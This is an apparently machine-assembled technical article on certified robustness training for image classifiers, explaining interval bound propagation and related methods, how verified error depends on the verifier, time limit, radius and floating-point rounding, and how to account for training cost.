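# Training cost and verified error in certified robustness benchmarks: how to compare methods fairly

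## Certified training and the benchmarks used to compare it

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can prove, for a given input, that no small change to it would alter the network's prediction. Nearly all of the work concerns image classifiers and responds to their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the network misclassify it.

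A network that withstands known attacks may still have this weakness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a network that looked robust and an image of a handwritten eight. The network still classified the image as an eight after a standard attack of 200 steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search over the same permitted changes then found a version that the network classified as a two.

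### The threat model and the training objective

A proof needs an exact definition of which changes count as small. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images in which no input value differs from the original by more than a perturbation radius ε. All the values may change at once, each in either direction. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value shift by up to eight steps. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so there are too many combinations to try one by one. Other threat models exist, but Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) restrict their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, to ℓ∞ because they know of no scalable deterministic certified training method for other norms.

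Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average of a loss L, a number that grows as the network favours wrong classes over the correct one. Robust training lowers the average of the worst loss inside the ball:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, x an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, and E the average over the training data. Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so every practical method replaces it with another quantity.

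Adversarial training substitutes the result of an attack. The common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the ball, nudges every input value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside, and repeats. The loss at the point it finds can only equal or fall short of the true maximum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, spell out the consequence: pushing down a lower bound gives no guarantee that the maximum comes down with it. Certified training in its original form substitutes a proved upper bound. If that bound is low, the true worst case must be low too. The three quantities always stand in the same order:

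loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound

Results in CTBench show how much the choice of training method matters. On the CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, an adversarially trained network misclassified only 11.33% of unmodified test images and still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under strong attack. Yet the verifier, the program that searches for proofs, certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design, trained on an upper bound, misclassified 32.51% of unmodified images, but the verifier proved 55.99% of the test set robust. The adversarially trained network may well be robust on more than 55.99% of the images, but nobody can prove it in a practical amount of time.

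### Interval bound propagation

The upper bound most often comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron. Mao and colleagues illustrate it in CTBench with a network of two inputs and one neuron:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1. Their sum then lies between −2 and 2. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The network subtracts this output from 2, so its final output also lies between 0 and 2. This arithmetic proves that the network cannot return a negative number for any of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

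For a whole layer it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, which includes convolutions, turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with every entry made positive. The new lower bound is μ′ − r′ and the new upper bound is μ′ + r′. In the toy network both weights are 1, so the centre stays at 0 and the radius becomes 1 + 1 = 2. If the weight on x₂ were −3, the radius would be 1 + 3 = 4: negative weights widen an interval as much as positive ones do. For ReLU, the rule is simply to apply the function to each end:

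l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u)

IBP computes an interval for each class's score. It then takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each of the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network is proven robust on that input. Putting these worst-case scores into the usual loss function gives the upper bound used for training. According to Gowal and colleagues, calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

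Interval bounds are fast to compute but loose, because they ignore how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) from the inputs above, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts one range of 0 to 2 from another and returns −2 to 2. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) gives an example of a small network in which the correct class always scores at least 0.3 higher than the wrong one, so the network is robust. The interval bound allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6, so the proof fails. The looseness also compounds with depth. In the paper's measurements, most linear and convolutional layers widened the intervals by a factor of between 10 and 100.

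Training with tighter bounds has mostly not produced better networks. Müller and colleagues report that training with plain intervals consistently beats training with more precise bounds, and like earlier work, they attribute this to the harder optimisation problems that precise bounds create. Another part of the explanation is that the network's weights adapt during training until the interval bounds are fairly tight, as Gowal and colleagues found. This restricts what the network can learn, which is why networks trained this way do badly on unmodified images.

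### The phases of a schedule

A certified training run usually has three phases: clean training at radius zero, a ramp-up in which the radius grows to its target, and training at the full radius. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. They spent 1 epoch on clean training, 80 on ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. The radius grew exponentially over the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that, so that it stayed small while training was least stable. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by five at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140.

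Training starts at radius zero and increases the radius gradually because interval bounds on an untrained network are extremely wide, which Shi and colleagues attribute to how earlier work initialized the weights. A very loose upper bound gives little guidance for improving the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues observed that training on IBP alone frequently diverged. At radius zero, this difficulty doesn't arise because each interval is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. Each small increase in radius then makes the task only slightly harder than one the network already handles.

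Other settings may change along with the radius. Gowal and colleagues started with only the ordinary loss and gradually shifted weight to the certified loss until each counted for half. A longer ramp-up in such a method also lengthens this transition. Papers also define warm-up differently, so the lengths they report may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues use "warmup" for both clean training and ramp-up, while Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use "warm-up" only for the clean epochs.

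### The methods

IBP is the oldest method still appearing in comparisons, and the others build on it. In recent papers, the name usually refers to the version by Shi and colleagues rather than the 2018 original. They changed the initial weights, added batch normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps neuron values in a steady range) after every layer but the last, and penalised wide bounds during ramp-up.

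CROWN-IBP, from Zhang and colleagues, runs IBP forward through the network and then works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. This gives a tighter bound on the final scores. In most settings it shifts to pure IBP during ramp-up. The computation it needs grows with the number of classes because it bounds a separate margin for each wrong class. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) avoids this growth through loss fusion, which bounds the loss itself as one number.

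Loss fusion saves time but can change the result. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues tried a form of CROWN-IBP that never shifts to pure IBP. Its verified error, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, was 43.61% without loss fusion and 60.44% with it. A table that lists only "CROWN-IBP" doesn't show whether loss fusion was used.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, uses an attack to find an adversarial image, then draws a small box around it, keeping the box inside the full ball. It runs IBP on the small box only. Adjusting the ratio of the small radius to ε moves the method between near-adversarial training and ordinary IBP.

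*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. TAPS runs IBP through the early layers, then searches inside the resulting box for an attack on the remaining layers. IBP overstates the worst case and the attack search understates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS follows the same procedure but starts from SABR's small box.

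MTL-IBP is the simplest of the newer methods. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) add the loss under attack, weighted by 1 − α, to the IBP loss, weighted by α. The useful value of α depends heavily on the radius. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues searched for α between 0.01 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but between 0.4 and 0.6 at 8/255.

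IBP and CROWN-IBP train on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP train on a surrogate that combines attacks with bounds and may fall below the worst-case loss. Using a surrogate does not weaken the final guarantee, because the verifier checks the trained network and its proof is valid whatever loss was used in training. However, networks trained this way are harder to verify, so these methods rely on slower, more precise verifiers.

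Researchers disagree about why the surrogates work. Mao and colleagues, who introduced TAPS, attribute it to more accurate estimates of the worst-case loss. On a small network for handwritten digits, the mean error of SABR's estimate was about six times smaller than that of IBP's, and TAPS reduced the error about five times further. De Palma and colleagues found that a closer estimate did not necessarily give a better network. They think the surrogates work because a single parameter can move the loss all the way from the attack to the bound, so that one can tune it to the problem. If they are right, a surrogate method's results depend considerably on how carefully researchers tuned that parameter.

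### CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and CNN-7

Most comparisons use two image collections. One is CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in 10 classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, and has 10,000 test images. Researchers usually report results at radii 2/255 and 8/255, and the results differ so much that the two are almost separate benchmarks. At 2/255, the newer surrogate methods improve greatly on IBP. At 8/255, the best methods lie close together, and all of them fail to certify well over half of the test images.

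TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the standard perturbation radius is 1/255. The task is difficult even without perturbations. Mao and colleagues trained a network for CTBench without aiming for robustness, and it classified only 47.96% of the images correctly. The official test images have no public labels, so Shi and colleagues followed earlier work in scoring their networks on the validation set. This means that anyone tuning a method has access to the images used to rank it.

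The usual network is CNN-7. The version Shi and colleagues describe has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and a final layer that outputs class scores. It has more than 10 million parameters, which is small for an image classifier today but large for a verifier, since the computation needed for precise verification can grow exponentially with network size. The name covers several variants. Xu and colleagues' version lacked batch normalisation after the fully connected layer, and the CTBench version for TinyImageNet doubles the stride of the last convolution to save computation.

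Certified training methods are tested on the same datasets and radii, with nearly the same network, so readers may rank them by verified error alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 66.94% for CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues later reported 65.03% for their improved IBP, and the published figure for SABR is 64.87%. Judged only by these figures, the methods have improved steadily.

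The first of those gains, 1.91 percentage points, came with a new initialisation and new penalties on loose bounds. But Shi and colleagues also trained for 160 epochs instead of 3,200, used batch normalisation throughout, trained at 8/255 instead of 8.8/255, and compared the best of their five runs with a single earlier run. The step to SABR, 0.16 points or 16 images in 10,000, came with a change of verifier, from plain interval bounds to a much more precise search for proofs. Kaulen and colleagues add that each such figure reflects one chosen balance between verified error and standard error (the share of unmodified images that the network misclassifies), and that a different choice could reorder the methods. A lower verified error may therefore reflect differences other than the training method.

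## What verified error means and how it is measured

Verified error depends on both how a network behaves around each test image and how much of that behaviour a particular verification program proves. People comparing training methods mainly want to know how the network behaves, but they can only measure this through what the program proves.

### From margins to an error rate

Take a test image x with correct label y. Subtract the network's score for some other class i from its score for the correct class. The result is the margin against class i, and the network classifies the image correctly when all of its margins are positive. Robustness depends on the smallest margin anywhere in the ball of permitted changes:

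m(x, y) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and over i ≠ y of [ f(x + δ)_y − f(x + δ)_i ]

If m is positive, no permitted change alters the correct classification. If it is negative, at least one does. Computing m exactly is usually too expensive, so a verifier computes a lower bound that can never exceed m. A positive lower bound proves that m is positive too. Verified error counts the images for which no such proof turned up:

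verified error = (test images without a proof that m > 0) ÷ (all test images)

An image counts toward verified error if the network misclassifies it unchanged, if some permitted change causes a misclassification, or if the network is robust on that image but the verifier fails to prove it.

The definition of verified error includes the correct label, but not every paper on robustness uses the label. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls an input robust when no nearby input changes the network's own prediction, right or wrong. On one CIFAR-10 network, 46.12% of the test images met that criterion, but only 35.95% met it and were also classified correctly. The second figure corresponds to certified accuracy, which is 100% minus verified error.

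### Why the errors come in a fixed order

For any one network, four error rates always stand in the same order:

standard error ≤ error under attack ≤ true robust error ≤ verified error

If the network misclassifies an unmodified image, an attack succeeds with δ = 0, so every standard error is also an error under attack (provided the attack checks the unmodified image). If an attack succeeds, it has found a point in the ball that the network misclassifies, so the image counts towards the true robust error, the share of images with at least one such point. No valid proof of robustness can exist for an image with such a point, so it also counts towards verified error.

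The last step assumes that the verifier never proves anything false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual terms: a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The ordering requires only soundness, because incompleteness can only make verified error larger than it has to be.

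Nobody can observe the true robust error of a large network directly. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues (2026) treat it as a value in an interval, with a verifier giving the upper bound and an attack giving the lower bound. In the CTBench results published by Mao and colleagues, the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a standard error of 21.18%. Its adversarial accuracy was 67.69%, so its error under attack was 32.31%, and its verified error was 35.59%. The true robust error therefore lies between 32.31% and 35.59%. The gap corresponds to 328 of the 10,000 test images, for which the attacks found no perturbation that caused a misclassification and the verifier could not prove that none existed.

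The ordering applies only to a single network, set of images and radius. A network with lower verified error than another may still have higher true robust error if the other is harder to verify.

### A robust input that a verifier cannot prove

A margin with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how a verifier can fail. Suppose two separate neurons happen to compute the same thing:

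m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The two terms cancel, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere and the input is robust. IBP bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails.

CROWN, the method from which CROWN-IBP takes its backward pass and the straight lines around each ReLU, does better because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. On this interval, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and it never falls below a·x for any slope a between 0 and 1. Using the lower line for the neuron with the plus sign and the upper line for the other gives

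m(x) ≥ 0.5 + a·x − (x + 1)/2 = (a − 0.5)·x

With a slope of 0 or 1, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.5, no better than IBP. With a slope of 0.5, the lowest value is 0. This is the best bound this pair of lines can give, but it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. The slope can vary, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 and bounding each half with lines gives a bound of 0.5. Both neurons output 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x ≥ 0, so they are linear in each half, the lines match them exactly, and the two terms cancel. Splitting is not enough with interval arithmetic, which in the upper half still subtracts one range of 0 to 1 from another and gives −0.5 again.

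### Incomplete verifiers, branch and bound, and timeouts

Of the verifiers used in certified training papers, IBP takes the least compute. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds only for the final margin. CROWN also uses them for the inner layers, which takes longer but usually proves more images robust. All three verifiers are incomplete, so an image they fail to verify may or may not be robust.

A branch-and-bound verifier picks an unstable neuron, meaning one whose ReLU input can be negative or positive within the ball, and treats the two cases as separate subproblems. It bounds each one with a fast method, drops any it can prove, and splits the rest again. The image is robust if every subproblem is proved, and not robust if the search finds a point that the network misclassifies. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k subproblems, which is about a billion for k = 30.

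Three verifiers of this kind appear in the comparisons below. MN-BaB tightens its bounds by considering several neurons jointly. OVAL is an older alternative built on the same principles. α,β-CROWN runs on GPUs and combines α-CROWN's adjustable slopes with a technique that uses each split as an extra constraint when computing the bounds. It came first in the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

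Branch and bound is complete in theory, but every evaluation stops it after some time limit. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. In certified training papers, an image that times out counts as an error. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver 10 minutes per image, switched to a looser method if that ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. For one small network for handwritten digits, they had 3, 18 and 58 timeouts at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and calculated that the verified error could therefore be too high by at most 0.03, 0.18 and 0.58 percentage points.

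Most evaluations save time by running faster verifiers first. Mao and colleagues tried IBP, then CROWN-IBP, and used MN-BaB only on the remaining images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a longer sequence of IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and then α,β-CROWN, with limits of 400 seconds for the branch-and-bound stage and 1,000 seconds per image overall. Both papers could list a 1,000-second limit even though they allow different amounts of branching.

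Such a chain certifies every input that any of its verifiers would certify alone, because one valid proof from any of them is enough. It can also certify more than the tightest verifier does alone. In an example from Maleki and colleagues, a fast verifier certified 14% of a set of digit images, and a tighter but much slower one certified 22% in 156 minutes. Running the fast one first and the slow one on the remainder certified 36% in 72 minutes. In principle, the tighter verifier should have certified every image the fast one did, but it failed to converge on some inputs.

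### The choice of verifier can reverse a ranking

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues ran verifiers of increasing strength on the same six networks. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives adversarial accuracy, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy.

| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
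| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

MTL-IBP ranks first and IBP last under MN-BaB, and the order reverses under the IBP verifier. Switching from the IBP verifier to MN-BaB raises the MTL-IBP network's verified accuracy from 0.62% to 64.41% with the same weights, but raises the IBP-trained network's by only 1.77 points. MTL-IBP also ranks last when CROWN-IBP is the verifier, at 23.31%.

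The networks' unstable neurons help explain this. By sampling points in the ball, Mao and colleagues found that at least 0.97% of neurons in the IBP-trained network switch between active and inactive, and interval bounds put the share at 1.26% at most. For the MTL-IBP network, the same two figures were 1.53% and 3.42%. The MTL-IBP network therefore has more neurons to split on, and interval bounds overestimate their number by more, so a verifier that relies on intervals has little chance of succeeding on it.

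Gowal and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on one verifier's bounds tends to make a network easy for that verifier to certify and hard for others, so they used an exact solver to keep the comparison fair. This also lowered the verified error of their own IBP-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 55.88% with interval bounds to 49.98% with the exact solver at 2/255, and from 68.44% to 67.96% at 8/255. The 0.48-point drop at 8/255 is three times the 0.16-point gap between the published SABR result and the improved IBP result, so a better verifier alone could account for a gap of that size.

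The choice between two strong verifiers matters far less. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues dropped OVAL from their main experiments because running both took much longer and certified hardly any more images.

Adversarial accuracy shows which differences in verified error would remain with a perfect verifier. The IBP-trained network has a true robust error between 43.90% and 44.01%, while MTL-IBP's is at most 35.59%, so better verification could not put the IBP-trained network ahead. The intervals for MTL-IBP (32.31% to 35.59%), STAPS (33.91% to 35.79%) and SABR (34.44% to 36.39%) overlap heavily. MTL-IBP has the lowest verified error of the three, but these figures don't establish that it has the lowest true robust error, even before allowing for chance in a sample of 10,000 images.

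Researchers who tune with a fast verifier in place of a stronger one can also misjudge which networks are best. Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking of their best networks under CROWN with the ranking under α,β-CROWN, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders match. At radius 8/255, the correlation was 1.00 for IBP and 0.98 for MTL-IBP. At 2/255, it fell to 0.74 and 0.33. These numbers are rough because each comes from only 10 to 13 networks, all of which had already done well under the fast verifiers. They suggest that tuning with a fast verifier is safest at the larger radius and least reliable for the surrogate methods at the smaller one.

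### How long verification takes

A strong verifier takes a long time to run on a whole test set. If each of 10,000 images reached a 1,000-second limit, the total would be about 116 days. Most images finish much sooner, but the times in CTBench are still long. The table gives the times in seconds for the full set of images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
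|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 130,000 | 19,000 | 4,900 |
| CROWN-IBP | 190,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| SABR | 160,000 | 65,000 | 18,000 |
| TAPS | 110,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| STAPS | 300,000 | 42,000 | 26,000 |
| MTL-IBP | 270,000 | 56,000 | 5,100 |

Verifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took 75 hours, an average of 27 seconds per image and over seven times as long as training it. Mao and colleagues used an Nvidia L4 GPU for the first and last columns and an older RTX 2080 Ti for the middle one, so only times within a column are directly comparable. Even so, 2/255 was by far the slowest setting. Kaulen and colleagues found the same pattern on a single type of GPU. They attribute it to complete verifiers adding the most at this radius, whereas in the other settings faster verifiers already certify most of the images that can be certified.

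Times from different papers are even harder to compare. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on the much faster H100 GPU, also with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and needed 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Their networks and verifier were different, so the extra time doesn't mean their setup was less efficient. For TinyImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists 154,000 seconds for its new method, about six times the longest CTBench figure. But some of the work ran on slices of a GPU and some on whole A100 or H100 GPUs, so the number of seconds doesn't measure the amount of computation. The time limit isn't comparable across GPUs either, because an H100 can perform many more splits in 1,000 seconds than an L4 can.

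### Short limits or long ones

Kaulen and colleagues tested how much of this time is necessary. Verifying ten MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 1,311 hours in total with the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and about 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 hours to 227. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but the totals fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

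The goal was to find the Pareto front, the set of results in which neither standard nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. The shorter limit of 100 seconds recovered most of the networks on it. Longer limits raised certified accuracy somewhat but didn't change the shape of the front much. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, and the savings were smaller. The time fell from 208 hours to 119 for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 for SABR.

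On this basis, Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images. Long limits also restrict the research to groups with large computing clusters. Fast verification is useful in practice too, since anyone who wants a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier again. The organisers of the previous year's competition accepted a set of problems with deliberately short limits for a similar reason. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) argues that a single proof can take several days, which is hard to justify, especially where safety is at stake.

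A longer time limit can only add proofs, so it brings verified error closer to the true robust error. Kaulen and colleagues recommend long limits for final published results and warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks, which are quicker to verify. When they compared architectures with a limit of 300 seconds, they cautioned that wider networks might have had a larger lead with more time. A short limit could also disadvantage MTL-IBP and STAPS, because more of their certified images depend on branch and bound.

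The two positions conflict less than they seem to. On CIFAR-10, 100 seconds of branch and bound on an H100 was enough to identify the better networks, but this doesn't support verifying only with IBP or CROWN-IBP. When two published results differ by a few tenths of a point, the time limit and hardware need to match, or the comparison may favor the method whose verifier ran longer.

### What a fixed radius leaves open

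A heading such as "CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255" describes the test, but the radius is easy to misapply. It refers to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, as Gowal and colleagues specify, whereas networks often receive rescaled values. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues subtracted the dataset's mean from the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images and divided by its standard deviation. The radius then has to be divided by the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation of a colour channel is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 becomes 32/255 in the units that the network receives. Someone who applied 8/255 to the rescaled values would be testing at only 2/255 on the original pixel scale, and would report a misleadingly low verified error.

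The heading also leaves out the training radius, which may be larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a larger radius helped their networks generalise, and for handwritten digits they used a network trained at 0.2 for the test at 0.1. In CTBench, every method tested on digits at 0.1 also used a training radius of 0.2. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues tried training at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius, and chose 3/255 for SABR and STAPS and 2/255 for the other methods. In SABR, the box is shrunk to a tenth of the training radius, so the interval bounds covered a radius of only 0.3/255. MTL-IBP used 2/255 for its bounds and 4/255 for its attack.

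Like the surrogate losses, the choice of training radius doesn't invalidate the final guarantee, but it matters for a comparison. Kaulen and colleagues let the training radius vary between one and two times the test radius. They found that it strongly influenced IBP's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, where larger values gave higher certified accuracy. CTBench had kept it equal to the test radius in both settings. A new method that trains at a larger radius may therefore beat an older one that doesn't, though the older one might have gained just as much from the same change.

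Verified errors at different test radii aren't comparable. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so a given network's true robust error can only stay the same or rise as the radius grows. The MTL-IBP networks in CTBench have verified errors of 35.59% at 2/255 and 64.59% at 8/255. The lower figure isn't a better result, because it was measured at a smaller radius, and the two figures come from different networks, each trained for its own radius.

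Results under different norms are even harder to compare, because neither set of permitted changes necessarily contains the other. Murray evaluated a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141 in the ℓ2 norm, which limits the straight-line distance between two images. The ℓ2 ball of that radius includes an image with a single value changed by about 36/255, far more than an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows. It excludes the image in which all 3,072 values change by 2/255, because that image is about 0.43 away. To run a verifier built for ℓ∞, Murray divided the radius by the square root of 3,072 and obtained 0.00254, or about 0.65/255. The resulting box fits inside the ℓ2 ball but covers only part of it. Murray's network had a certified accuracy of 35.95%, close to the 35.41% of the MTL-IBP network in CTBench at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but this doesn't show that the two networks are equally robust.

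### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

The definition of m treats the network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 1 in double precision but to 0 in single precision, because the intermediate result has no room for the last digit. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which may vary from run to run on parallel hardware. A proof about the real-valued network therefore does not automatically cover the deployed program.

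Szász and colleagues exploited this gap by building networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and misbehave only when those features are present. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the networks' actual outputs. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier would not have helped, because its proof would still be about a network that differs from the one actually running.

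Murray's 2026 experiments most directly address whether this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. They used a certifier that had been formally proved correct on the assumption that the network computes with real numbers. A search found false certificates on all three image classifiers tested, even though the certifier uses a cautious bound on how fast the scores can change with the input, which might have been expected to leave room for rounding. The search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

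Murray then altered the weights of a digit classifier, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in single precision, neighbouring numbers around one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors overwhelm the small differences that determine the classification. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, the attack found a permitted change that altered the prediction. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the attack refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

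Rounding is thus unlikely to explain a difference of several points in verified error for ordinary benchmark networks. But the evidence for CNN-7 is indirect, because Murray tested fully connected networks, mostly with a certifier that leaves a lot of slack. Complete verifiers leave less, and Murray cites earlier work that found false certificates from them by looking for inputs almost exactly ε away from the point where the prediction changes. Murray also lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in both the network's calculations and their own.

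Rounding also affects attacks. In earlier editions of the verification competition, a counterexample still counted if it exceeded the stated input limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. Since 2026, the input has to respect the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the answer still earns full points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

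Verifiers that account for rounding in the network currently certify much less. Murray's method lowered certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% using measurements from a more precise run of the network. With an established alternative, run on the smaller ℓ∞ box, certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray set it up to count only part of the rounding. The loss was often small on other tasks. On handwritten digits, for example, Murray's method lost less than a quarter of a percentage point.

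Another approach is to verify the program code itself, with its actual number formats and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for networks hide these details, and that general-purpose software verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Murray puts the largest network in one benchmark for such tools at 170,000 parameters, whereas CNN-7 has more than 10 million.

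## What a training run costs

The cost of training depends on how long the schedule is and how much work each step takes. A step processes one batch, a small group of training images, and ends with an update of the weights. The work per step can change from one phase of the schedule to the next, so the total is a sum over phases:

total training cost = sum over phases of (epochs × batches per epoch × cost per batch)

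CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With the usual batch size of 128, an epoch takes 391 batches, and 160 epochs make 62,560 weight updates. Using CNN-7 and one RTX 2080 Ti, Shi and colleagues measured 54.8 seconds for an epoch of IBP training at the full radius, or about 0.14 seconds per batch. An epoch of ordinary training took 30.0 seconds.

### Epochs, parameters, operations and GPU time

The number of epochs is easy to report and doesn't depend on the machine, but it doesn't show how much computation each pass through the data takes. Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet, yet the TinyImageNet run took 3.7 times as long (35,270 seconds against 9,512). TinyImageNet has twice as many training images, each with four times as many pixels, so an epoch should take about eight times as long; the measured ratio was 7.9.

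Training for the same number of epochs doesn't guarantee the same number of weight updates, because that also depends on batch size. Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images to make full use of modern GPUs, although larger batches had hurt performance in their preliminary experiments. With that batch size, 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 make 15,680 updates, a quarter of the usual number.

A parameter count indicates how much memory the weights need, but it is a poor guide to training time. In CNN-7, the hidden fully connected layer connects 32,768 inputs to 512 neurons, so it has 16.8 million weights, about 98% of the total. But it performs only about 11% of the multiplications in a forward pass. The convolutional layers perform nearly all the rest because they apply the same few weights at every position in the image.

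Operation counts avoid this problem and don't depend on hardware, but a GPU runs many operations in parallel, so time doesn't rise in proportion to the count. Doubling the number of filters in every convolution of CNN-7 roughly doubles the parameters and multiplies the arithmetic by about 3.8. When Kaulen and colleagues searched for good IBP settings, the search took only 1.7 times as long on the wide network as on the original.

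GPU time is closest to what a research group pays for, but it depends on the GPU and the software. CTBench reports 11,000 seconds for a 240-epoch IBP run on CIFAR-10 with CNN-7 on an RTX 2080 Ti. At the speeds Shi and colleagues measured with the same network and GPU model, the run should have taken about 14,300 seconds. A difference of about 20% between two papers' times may therefore have nothing to do with the training methods, even when the GPU model is the same.

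### Timing the 160-epoch schedule

Shi and colleagues timed an epoch in each phase and multiplied by the schedule. Their improved IBP took 64.0 seconds per epoch during clean training and ramp-up, when it also computes penalties on loose bounds, and 54.8 seconds at the full radius:

1 × 64.0 + 80 × 64.0 + 79 × 54.8 ≈ 9,513 seconds

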